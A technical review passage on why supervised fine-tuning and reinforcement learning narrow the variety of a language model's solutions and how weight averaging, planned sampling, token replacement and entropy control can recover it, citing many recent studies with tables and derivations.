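A reasoning model's answers might be alike because its written reasoning leads every sample to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the three Olmo 3 Think checkpoints by starting each response with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer directly.

Accuracy fell by 8% on instruction following, 18% on GSM8K, and 32% on geometry and on HumanEval. The final answers stayed about as similar in meaning as before at every stage of training, with small exceptions on two tasks. The average distance in meaning between answers rose by 0.025 on instruction following, where training had lowered it by 0.153, and by 0.046 on short stories, where training had lowered it by about 0.34.

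Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and doesn't come from the reasoning format. They tested this by giving the models an empty reasoning block, which the models had never learned to work with. The test also measured only final answers and not the reasoning that leads to them, so it can't show whether the weights still hold other solutions. The first Instruct stage, which trained the narrowed Think model further, regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity, probably because its training data came from more sources.

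### Averaging weights with an earlier checkpoint

A developer who has saved an early checkpoint can average its weights with those of the latest one:

w = δ · w₀ + (1 − δ) · wₜ

Here w₀ is the early weights, wₜ is the latest weights, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Dang and colleagues set δ to 1/2 and took w₀ from the end of the first epoch of supervised fine-tuning, whereas the original method used the pretrained weights.

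For some values of δ, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the latest checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Choosing at random between the two checkpoints could not do this, because its accuracy would always lie between theirs. Averaging reduced the mean error and made success more even across problems, which raising the temperature had not done. On GSM8K, no checkpoint reached the final averaged model's pass@k at any of four temperatures up to 1.6.

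The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Dang and colleagues then tried averaging on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, combining the checkpoint from its third epoch with the one from its fifth and final epoch. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k on AIME 2024, though that test has only 30 problems.

### Solutions that the model no longer starts

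*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) offers an explanation for why averaging helps. Zhou and Li studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Zhou and Li group solutions into families by their first number and first operator, so these two belong to the same family because both begin with "4 ×".

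Because a program can list every solution to such a puzzle, Zhou and Li could measure solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appear among a model's samples. Coverage is stricter than pass@k, which requires only one correct answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured it at step 50, when its answers first had a reliable format, and again at step 275. Pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while solution coverage with 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In a public GRPO run, solution coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

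Valid solutions became less likely during training mainly because of their opening tokens, up to the first operator. Across 1,530 valid solutions, these tokens were about 90 times less likely on average under a late checkpoint than under an early one, while later tokens were only about 1.3 times less likely. The opening covers about two tokens and the rest about eleven, but the opening still accounted for roughly three quarters of the drop in log-probability.

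The late model could still complete many of the solutions it had stopped starting. When Zhou and Li gave it only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate at which it completed a solution in the chosen family rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Picking the remaining steps at random would succeed about 7% of the time. The twelvefold rise somewhat overstates the improvement, because the model solved only 6% of attempts with this prompt and no opening, compared with 28.5% with its normal prompt.

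They then compared several remedies on 100 puzzles, with 64 samples each.

| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt that asks for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Step-50 model's token scores mixed in during reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Layers 20 to 28 blended with their step-50 weights | 30.5% | 15.2% |
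| Half the samples drawn from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the layers raised solution coverage by 4.1 points, a 37% relative increase, without reducing accuracy. Pass@1 also rose, but that could be due to chance. Most of the lost solutions seem to have stayed missing, because the step-50 model reached 33.7% coverage with five times as many samples. Drawing half the samples from the old checkpoint recovered more solutions, but those samples were much less accurate.

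Raising the temperature worked better in a wider test than in this table. With 320 samples, a temperature of 2.0 and a min-p cutoff, solution coverage rose from about 11% to 19.4%, while pass@1 fell from 28% to 23.8%. Without any cutoff, pass@1 at that temperature was 0.9%. A user who can check answers might accept the lower pass@1 for the added coverage, though coverage was still far below its step-50 level.

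The pattern also appears outside puzzles, though less clearly. On a GSM8K problem about how many cookies someone baked last year, a 7-billion-parameter base model worked backward from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. The version trained with reinforcement learning never did so in 64 attempts. Zhou and Li also gave trained models first calculations that only the base model had used. The trained models then reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

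Zhou and Li also found that the variety of first calculations in an Olmo 3 model's reasoning hardly changed between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. The similar final answers that Karouzos and colleagues found may therefore hide more varied reasoning. But Zhou and Li give no figure for the Olmo base model, so it is unknown how much variety, if any, was lost during supervised fine-tuning.

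### Borrowing single tokens from the trained model

A model can keep its accuracy gains without the narrowing only if the two come from different changes to the model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how far they can be separated, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version of it trained with GRPO. At each position, a program compares the two models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. If these differ, it writes the trained model's choice; otherwise, it samples a token from the base model as usual.

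Only about 4% of positions used the trained model's choice, but the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. The table shows the results on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 61.64% |
| Trained model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 61.40% |
| Token replacement | 18.98% | 41.69% | 67.50% |
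| Mixture of whole responses | 19.00% | 38.78% | 61.45% |

Token replacement kept most of the gain in accuracy and solved about seven more problems than the trained model in 256 attempts. Its lead over the trained model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, while its lead over the base model is less certain, at −0.3 to 10.7. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter pair, where pass@256 was 72.5% with token replacement, 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base model.

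The mixture in the last row tests whether any combination of the two models would do as well. For each attempt, the program chose the trained model with a probability of 92% and the base model otherwise, which gave the same accuracy as token replacement. Only about 20 of 256 attempts came from the base model, and coverage stayed at the trained model's level. The gain in coverage from token replacement evidently depends on combining the models within a response.

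Part of the accuracy gain came from the opening word "Alright", which the trained model nearly always used. Forcing the base model to begin with it raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2% in a separate run. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

Token replacement kept more variety than the trained model. Sixteen responses to a problem had, on average, 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters) from the base model, 9.7 with token replacement and 3.2 from the trained model. But Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown that lost diversity causes the difference in coverage. Token replacement is a new way of generating text and may solve more problems for other reasons. It also runs both models at every position, so equal numbers of attempts do not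 use equal computation. Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to study training, not as a practical method.

### Sending attempts down different routes

Another option is to assign each attempt a method in advance. In the earlier example, one method works 40% of the time and the other never does. Splitting four attempts evenly between them, instead of using one for all four, raised the chance of success from 43.5% to 64%. Choosing a method at random for each attempt would raise it to 59%, so most of the benefit here comes from not committing to one method for all four attempts.

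If the two methods succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, an even split of k attempts gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) · (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

Two independent samples, each equally likely to use either method, can never do better than one sample from each method, because the product of the two methods' failure rates is at most the square of their average.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, tested this on a version of Countdown in which the model writes out its search. Each training example used either depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation until it fails, or breadth-first search, which compares several partial solutions at each stage. After ordinary fine-tuning, models used one algorithm much more often than the other on many problems, even when the training data contained equal numbers of examples of each.

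Both remedies require training. One fine-tunes a separate model on each of the two algorithms, and the other fine-tunes a single model on examples labeled with the algorithm they use. At inference, the attempts are split evenly between the two models or labels. With separate models, pass@1024 rose by up to 8% on ordinary puzzles and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one of the algorithms could realistically solve. Pass@1 was about the same or slightly lower.

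The method also worked with two teacher models instead of two algorithms. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well with 256 attempts as one trained ordinarily on both teachers' solutions did with 1,024. Clustering examples by their effect on the model's weights can supply labels when the training data has none. These results show more about keeping variety during fine-tuning than about restoring it afterwards. Asking a model to use a particular method would need no training, but the three researchers consider that unreliable.

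One version of planned test-time scaling needs no training. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a base model wrote, in one response, four different outlines for solving a problem. An unchanged Qwen3 reasoning model then wrote a full solution from each outline, and the program repeated both steps until it had 64 solutions. Reasoning models planned poorly because they tended to settle on one strategy and start solving the problem.

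A second version trains the planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever at least one of the four solutions is right. The reasoning model still doesn't change. The table covers AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, with a planner the same size as the reasoning model.

| Reasoning model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Independent samples | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| | Untrained planner | 25.2% | 57.8% |
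| | Trained planner | 27.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3, 4B | Independent samples | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| | Untrained planner | 31.6% | 66.7% |
| | Trained planner | 39.8% | 70.0% |

With the untrained planner, the smaller model solved four more of the 90 problems and the larger model solved one more, but the larger model's single-attempt accuracy fell by more than five points. A smaller planner worked better with the larger model, raising pass@64 to 68.9% with almost no loss of single-attempt accuracy. Across five test sets, pass@64 improved by at most 6.7 points without training and 13.4 points with it.

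The reasoning models followed their outlines only about 70% of the time, and sometimes switched to another strategy when the first one failed. Asking for more than four to eight outlines at once brought no reliable gain. An outline can contain a useful idea the reasoning model lacked, so these gains don't prove that the model could once have solved every one of the newly solved problems on its own.

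Specific suggestions seem to work better than general requests for variety. Zhou and Li gained little by asking for a different method. Burton's theorem prover gained nothing from rephrased instructions but a good deal from prescribed first tactics.

### Suppressed or erased?

A solution that never appears in thousands of samples may still have a small probability, so samples alone can't show whether training suppressed or erased it. Giving the model the solution's opening is a better test. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Given one of these openings, the model completed a solution 52.9% of the time at step 275, compared with 47.5% at step 50, so training had suppressed these solutions without erasing them.

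The result was much weaker for a broader set of 276 openings that the late model never chose. Only 8.7% of attempts succeeded. Zhou and Li give no matching figure for the early model. Training may have erased some of these solutions, or the model may never have been able to complete them.

Some puzzles that seemed lost were also partly recoverable. The late model failed 33 puzzles that the step-50 model had solved, even with 2,048 attempts at each. But when Zhou and Li added a workable opening after one of its failed attempts, it completed a solution in that family 17.6% of the time. When it continued from the failed attempt without an opening, it produced a valid solution 11.7% of the time. In the original samples, the model had never answered these puzzles in a readable format, so at least part of the loss was a failure to finish properly.

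Reverting fully to an earlier model would recover suppressed solutions, but it could also lose new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that RLVR does teach a model to solve some new problems. The evidence for suppression is strongest on puzzles where only six to ten tokens of calculation follow the opening. A long proof or program requires a model to follow an unfamiliar approach for much longer, and in Zhou and Li's tests the outcome became less predictable as the amount of remaining reasoning increased.

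## Does a narrowed starting model learn less from reinforcement learning?

A narrowed starting model often learns less from reinforcement learning, at least when the narrowing comes from many passes over the same fine-tuning data. In several experiments, the most accurate fine-tuned checkpoint gained less than an earlier, less accurate one, and sometimes ended up less accurate. But other runs started from models with very different entropy and reached nearly the same results. Low entropy is a warning sign, but nobody has yet shown that it causes the poor results. The share of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts is usually a better predictor of how well it will do after reinforcement learning.

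### Why GRPO needs rollouts that disagree

Because GRPO scores each rollout against its group's average, a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong teaches the model nothing. If each of g independent rollouts is right with probability p, a group is uninformative in this way with probability

p^g + (1 − p)^g

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, also work out how much the rewards in a group vary on average, as a measure of how strong the training signal can be:

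1. Let m be the share of right answers in a group. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the variance within the group is m − m².
2. The average of m is p. The average of m² is p² + p(1 − p)/g, because the mean of g independent rewards has variance p(1 − p)/g.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives an expected variance of p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

For groups of eight, the two formulas give these values:

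| Success rate (p) | Uninformative groups | Expected reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.219 |
| 8.3% | 50% | 0.067 |
| 2% | 85% | 0.017 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.009 |

Aphale and Liu call the success rate in the second row a threshold, because below it most groups are uninformative. At such low rates p^8 is negligible, so setting (1 − p)^8 = 1/2 gives a threshold of p = 1 − 2^(−1/8), or 8.3%. The threshold falls to 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. By symmetry, most groups are also uninformative when p is above 91.7%, but there the model has little left to learn. Groups in which every rollout fails do more harm, because the problem stays unsolved.

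Narrowing can produce many uninformative groups without changing average accuracy. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another has a 99% chance on half the problems and a 1% chance on the rest. Both average 50%, but fewer than 1% of the first model's groups are uninformative, compared with 92% of the second's. In the two-question example from the first section, the base model got question 2 right 30% of the time, so it would fail all eight rollouts 6% of the time. The narrowed model got it right 1% of the time, so it would fail all eight 92% of the time.

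GRPO needs a mix of right and wrong answers to the same problem. Eight correct solutions provide no training signal even if each uses a different method, and eight attempts that share a method do provide one if only some of them are correct. Losing variety of method therefore weakens the signal only if it changes how often the model succeeds.

### What happens to equally good strategies

The group formula covers a single update. Dang and colleagues studied what happens over many updates, using a bandit, a standard simplified model of learning by trial and error. The learner chooses among K good strategies, which always earn a reward of 1, and one bad strategy, which earns 0. Each strategy has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

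REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm they analyzed, picks one strategy at a time. If it earns a reward, its score goes up and the others go down. On average, the score of good strategy i changes by

η · p_i · p_bad

where η is the step size, p_i is the probability of that strategy and p_bad is the probability of the bad one. Suppose the learner chooses a common good strategy 30% of the time, a rare good one 2% of the time and the bad one otherwise. The common strategy's score then rises 15 times as fast as the rare one's, so the ratio between them shifts even on average.

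As the bad strategy disappears, this average push fades, but chance keeps moving the scores. Each time the learner picks a good strategy, it becomes more likely to pick that one again. Dang and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, one good strategy ends up with all the probability, even if all K started out equal. Their proof tracks (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the leading strategy. This quantity falls on average and can't go below zero, so it must settle somewhere, and they show that it can only settle at zero, where p is 1.

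The result also holds for GRPO. But GRPO learns only from groups that include both a success and a failure, and these become rarer as the bad strategy disappears. The theorem describes the eventual outcome but doesn't bound how long it takes to reach.

A KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting from its starting distribution, changes the result. When REINFORCE with this penalty settles, no small shift of probability can gain more reward than it costs in penalty. This requires r_i − β log(p_i/p_i⁰) to be the same for every strategy, where r_i is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and p_i⁰ is the starting probability. Hence

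p_i ∝ p_i⁰ · e^(r_i/β)

All good strategies have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and keep their initial proportions. The 30% strategy stays 15 times as likely as the 2% one. If earlier fine-tuning had cut the rare one to 0.02%, the ratio would stay at 1,500 to 1. The penalty can preserve only the variety that remains after fine-tuning.

Neither theorem predicts lower accuracy after a narrow start. In the bandit without a penalty, the success rate approaches 100% whichever good strategy comes to dominate. A narrow start lowers accuracy only if the favored strategy fails on some problems and the model almost never samples the strategies that would solve them.

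### Starting from early, late and averaged checkpoints

Dang and colleagues also ran GRPO on their small Gemma and Qwen models from three starting points: an early fine-tuned checkpoint with the best pass@4, the last checkpoint, and the weight-averaged model.

Accuracy rose slowly when reinforcement learning started from the last checkpoint, faster from the early one, and most steadily from the averaged weights, which reached a higher pass@1 with less training data. The averaged model started with both higher accuracy and more varied answers, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered. The early checkpoint is better evidence that variety helps, because it learned faster than the last one despite starting with lower accuracy.

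*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) applied the same idea to a small model for long research tasks. It merged the base model's weights with the fine-tuned model's before reinforcement learning, partly so that the model could explore more.

### More fine-tuning, worse results after reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu varied only the length of supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 5,000 programming problems with solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained several checkpoints for the same 400 steps of GRPO on about 1,100 other problems, sampling eight programs per problem and rewarding only those that passed every unit test. The table shows averages over three runs, measured on 40 test problems.

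| Model and epochs of SFT | First-token entropy | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
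| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 86.0% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 85.4% | 88.8% | 87.5% |

With Qwen, longer fine-tuning raised accuracy before reinforcement learning but lowered peak pass@10 during it. A developer who picked the most accurate checkpoint would have picked the one with the lowest peak in every run. With DeepSeek, all checkpoints improved and reached similar final scores, without this reversal.

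The Qwen result looks much less dramatic in the last column. The peak figures come from 20 samples per problem, taken every 50 steps during training. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 samples per problem after training, the gap between the models fine-tuned for one epoch and for 5.8 epochs shrank from 32.5 points to 4.4. Picking the best of several measurements inflates a peak, but hardly by 20 points, and the number of samples shouldn't bias the estimate. With 128 samples, GRPO also lowered pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint, by 1.7 to 14.8 points, and the most heavily fine-tuned model still lost the most.

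The same pattern appears in applied work. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless-signal problems did noticeably worse when reinforcement learning began from the final fine-tuned checkpoint than from an intermediate one. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in software. Starting GRPO from the fifth-epoch checkpoint gave a pass@1 9.1% lower than starting from the third-epoch checkpoint, and pass@8 also fell sharply.

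### Does the threshold explain the collapse?

Aphale and Liu explain the Qwen result as a cycle. Long fine-tuning lowers entropy, so the rollouts in a group become nearly identical. Once the success rate falls below the 8.3% threshold, most groups stop providing a training signal, and the model can't recover. DeepSeek avoided this because its success rate was always at least four times the threshold.

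The threshold concerns accuracy, though, and diversity affects the formula only by changing the success rate. Before reinforcement learning, the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model had the highest pass@1 and pass@10 of the five. On the test problems, it would have produced fewer groups without a success than the others, so by this measure it started in the best position.

The timing doesn't fit well either. In the run Aphale and Liu describe in detail, this model's pass@1 dropped to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200, so more than half of the drop happened before it crossed the threshold. Groups with identical rewards produce no update, so they can't have started the decline, though they could have made it harder to reverse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay did further damage. But pass@10 then rose from 17.6% to 33.1% by step 400, so the model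 was still learning something.

The 85% figure for uninformative groups at step 200 is also uncertain, because it assumes that every problem has the same 2% success rate, a rate that comes from the test problems. The training problems were different, and Aphale and Liu had removed those that a moderately fine-tuned model always or never solved.

Aphale and Liu's attempted remedies also count against the simple account. A weak KL penalty lowered peak pass@10 for both the shortest and the longest fine-tuning runs. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every possible token. This raised entropy, and pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose to 60%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups would be uninformative if all problems were equally hard, yet peak pass@10 was only 21.4%, the lowest in the study. They point out that smoothing spreads probability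 over useless tokens as well as useful ones, so entropy alone isn't enough. Each test was a single run.

Their entropy measure is also narrow, because it covers only the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that models put most of their probability on one opening token, although the choice has little to do with whether the answer is right. Different openings did lead to different solutions, so the first token does affect diversity somewhat. But a model with low entropy on the first token can still have high entropy on later ones. DeepSeek after 5.8 epochs had lower first-token entropy than Qwen after one, and it trained without trouble.

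Across the 15 Qwen runs, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with pass@1. Entropy and pass@1 both changed with the length of fine-tuning, so these runs can't separate the effect of low entropy from the other effects of long fine-tuning.

### Other effects of long fine-tuning

One such effect is that the model becomes harder to change. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for two epochs with the same model fine-tuned for 32. The longer run cut token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. Each score below is the mean of two averages, one over five mathematics tests and one over three general tests.

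| Starting model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 epochs, then partly returned to the base model | 5.4% | 17.5% |

The 32-epoch model's gradients were much larger than the two-epoch model's throughout training, but its weights moved less. A lack of training signal doesn't seem to explain this, because it should have made the gradients small. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a loss of plasticity, meaning that the model responds less to further training. Large gradients that mostly cancel each other out would produce the same pattern.

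The last model in the table was made by averaging the overtrained weights with those of the base model, then resetting the few neurons most responsible for overconfident tokens to their base values. This nearly halved accuracy before reinforcement learning but gave the best result after it. Averaging alone was enough to reach 17.0%. A model's current accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it can improve.

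Developers normally train for far fewer than thirty-two epochs, and the effect was smaller in a second experiment with an 8-billion-parameter agent. The overtrained model finished eight points behind the moderately trained one on customer-service tasks for a retailer, but almost four points ahead on tasks for an airline.

Too little or too much fine-tuning can also make later reinforcement learning collapse. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed during reinforcement learning when it started from the epoch-1 or epoch-16 checkpoint, but not from the epoch-8 one. The epoch-16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 one, but also about five times the mismatch between the token probabilities computed during generation and during training. Such a mismatch makes updates unreliable because the algorithm miscalculates how likely the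 model was to generate its output.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to the source of the fine-tuning data. Another model wrote the solutions, and many of them contain continuations that the model being trained would rarely generate itself. Training on these continuations wastes effort because the model won't produce them in its own rollouts.

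One fine-tuning method weights each token by the probability of the rest of the solution under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If those probabilities are 2% and 72%, the weight is about 0.03, so the token has little effect on training. On logic puzzles, this method raised the final pass@1 of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 38.3%, from 13.1% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The method favors text that the model being trained is already likely to produce, so the result offers little support for the idea that more variety at the start is always better.

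### Predicting the result before training

In the largest study of the question, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used more than a million GPU hours and tested the models on seven sets of mathematics problems. In one setting, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning.

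They compared accuracy with two other predictors, pass@64 and validation loss. Validation loss measures how low a probability the model gives to correct solutions it hasn't trained on. It rises when a model concentrates its probability on its own way of writing, because other valid solutions then get very low probability. The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the final result, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

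| Model and what varied in SFT | Accuracy | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, epochs and amount of data | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 12B, epochs and amount of data | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, choice of examples | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Mistral 12B, choice of examples | 0.70 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Pass@64 and validation loss both predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than accuracy did. Still, models with higher accuracy after fine-tuning usually finished higher too, so the reversal in Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs isn't typical. Validation loss couldn't be used to compare different sets of examples, because it also depends on how closely each set resembles the validation data.

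The exceptions came mostly from repetition and easy data. Before reinforcement learning, models trained for eight epochs on the same examples scored better than models trained for two, but after it they scored worse. Training on short solutions raised accuracy quickly, but those models then improved less. Some repetition helped, since two epochs on half the data usually beat one epoch on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

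Pass@64 probably predicts performance after GRPO because GRPO can improve only on problems that the model sometimes solves. A more accurate model also scores higher on pass@64, so it doesn't measure diversity alone. Zhang and colleagues compared 19 models trained with different fine-tuning objectives and found that neither pass@k at large k nor majority-vote accuracy always predicted the models' final ranking.

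Kang and colleagues' Qwen3 models behaved differently. Fine-tuning raised their scores a lot, but they ended up with similar results whatever fine-tuning they had received. More epochs on the same data even made the final result worse, and in some cases reinforcement learning worked better on the base model without fine-tuning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a related experiment on checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Reinforcement learning could raise both pass@1 and pass@k when applied directly to these checkpoints, but it tended to narrow the outputs when it followed supervised fine-tuning.

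### Narrow starts that did no harm

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate starting models stayed ahead after reinforcement learning, although the gap narrowed considerably. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on data sets ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning to several of the resulting models.

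This work differs from the studies that found reversals in two ways. Its extra accuracy came largely from new problems and additional solutions, while Aphale and Liu repeated the same 5,000 examples. The team also adjusted the sampling temperature for the starting model, aiming for an entropy of about 0.3 at the adjusted temperature. A narrower model can therefore be sampled at a higher temperature during training, whereas Aphale and Liu used a temperature of 1 for every checkpoint.

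Lower entropy was an advantage in *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which changed the pretraining objective so that some models put more probability on the correct next token and others spread it more widely. After the same reinforcement learning, the lower-entropy models had higher average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and pass@64 than the higher-entropy models at 4 and 10 billion parameters. The higher-entropy models lost their entropy early in reinforcement learning, and their responses became much shorter.

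The concentrated models also had higher pass@k on mathematics and programming before reinforcement learning, so they had evidently lost improbable tokens without losing correct solutions. This fits the results on pass@64, and it shows that entropy can be a misleading way to compare models that learned to predict text in different ways.

Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, found that starting entropy had almost no effect on the outcome. Shen trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text on geometry problems with diagrams. One version learned by on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's token probabilities for them. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions, one with settings chosen for geometry and one with settings chosen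 to preserve other skills. All three then went through nearly the same GRPO training.

| Starting model | Entropy during RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.10–0.16, later 0.07–0.11 | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| SFT, set for geometry | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| SFT, set to preserve other skills | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% |

The distilled model began reinforcement learning with five to eight times the entropy of the other two. At the end, all three were within 1.1 points on pass@16. Their best validation accuracies ranged from 53.1% to 53.8%, and they differed by only about a point on a broader test of visual mathematics.

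Shen lists several limits. The distilled model trained on all 2,101 problems, while the fine-tuned ones saw only the 807 that the teacher had solved within four attempts, so the difference in entropy may come from the data instead of the method. Each training method had essentially one run, so the result can't rule out a small benefit. Other methods applied to the same model and problems have also reached about 53% to 55%, which suggests that no starting point would have led to a much higher score.

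### What could reconcile the results

One possible explanation for Shen's result is the group size. GRPO used groups of five, and the distilled model outperformed the two fine-tuned models only from about four samples on. With five rollouts, all three models had a similar chance of at least one success, so the distilled model's extra entropy gave GRPO few additional problems to learn from. The distilled model had a real advantage over at least one of the fine-tuned models at 16 samples, but GRPO never drew that many per group.

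The same data shows why the average success rate is a poor guide to the training signal. One of the fine-tuned models was right 43.5% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, 7% of its groups of five would have been uninformative. But on the test problems, four attempts all failed 41% of the time and eight attempts all failed 34% of the time, so at least a third of groups of five would contain no success. The training signal depends on how many problems the model solves occasionally, and a large change in entropy can leave that number almost the same.

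Differences in the problems and in starting ability could also explain the pattern. DeepSeek-Coder solved over 80% of its test problems within ten attempts before reinforcement learning, so most groups could contain a success after any amount of fine-tuning. The small Qwen coder had a pass@1 below 20%, so any drop in accuracy during the run would soon leave most groups without a success.

Researchers have also varied diversity in different ways. Training for more epochs can cause overfitting and unstable updates as well as low entropy, whereas adding new examples can raise accuracy without those side effects. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) points out that most earlier work varied the problems used for fine-tuning and paid less attention to how many different solutions the model sees for each problem.

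A cleaner test would compare starting models with equal accuracy and coverage but different entropy. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) comes fairly close. It fine-tuned agents in two ways that gave similar benchmark scores, then trained both with the same GRPO procedure. One version had learned to predict only its own actions, while the other had learned to predict the environment's replies as well. At 4 billion parameters, the second version kept more entropy late in training and finished with a higher reward. At 8 billion, it again kept more entropy, but both versions reached the same training reward. Because the second version had also learned how its environment responds, its advantage at the smaller size may have had little to do with diversity.

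## Can reinforcement learning continue once entropy has run out?

Reinforcement learning can continue much longer if the developer keeps entropy from running out. In several experiments, runs that kept some entropy went on improving after plain GRPO had stalled. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse also worked in one system. There is less evidence on models that have already collapsed. After 40 steps of ordinary RLVR, some but not all of these models had nearly caught up with one that had never collapsed.

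### How a run can stall

A later training stage starts with whatever variety the earlier stages left. If the model is nearly certain of its answers, its rollouts for a problem repeat each other, and it seldom finds a solution it doesn't already favor. Training then rewards the familiar solutions again, which makes the next rollouts even more alike. More groups of rollouts also end up all correct or all wrong, and these give GRPO no learning signal.

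Han Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that low entropy also limits the size of each update. The gradient is the direction in which a small change raises the average reward fastest, and its length measures how fast. That length is at most 2H, where H is the entropy of the whole answer. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the argument is short:

1. With a softmax, the gradient for option i is p_i(r_i − V), where p_i is the option's probability, r_i is its reward and V is the average reward.
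2. Let p be the probability of the most likely option. The other options together add at most 1 − p to the gradient's length. The top option also adds at most 1 − p, because its reward can't differ from the average by more than that.
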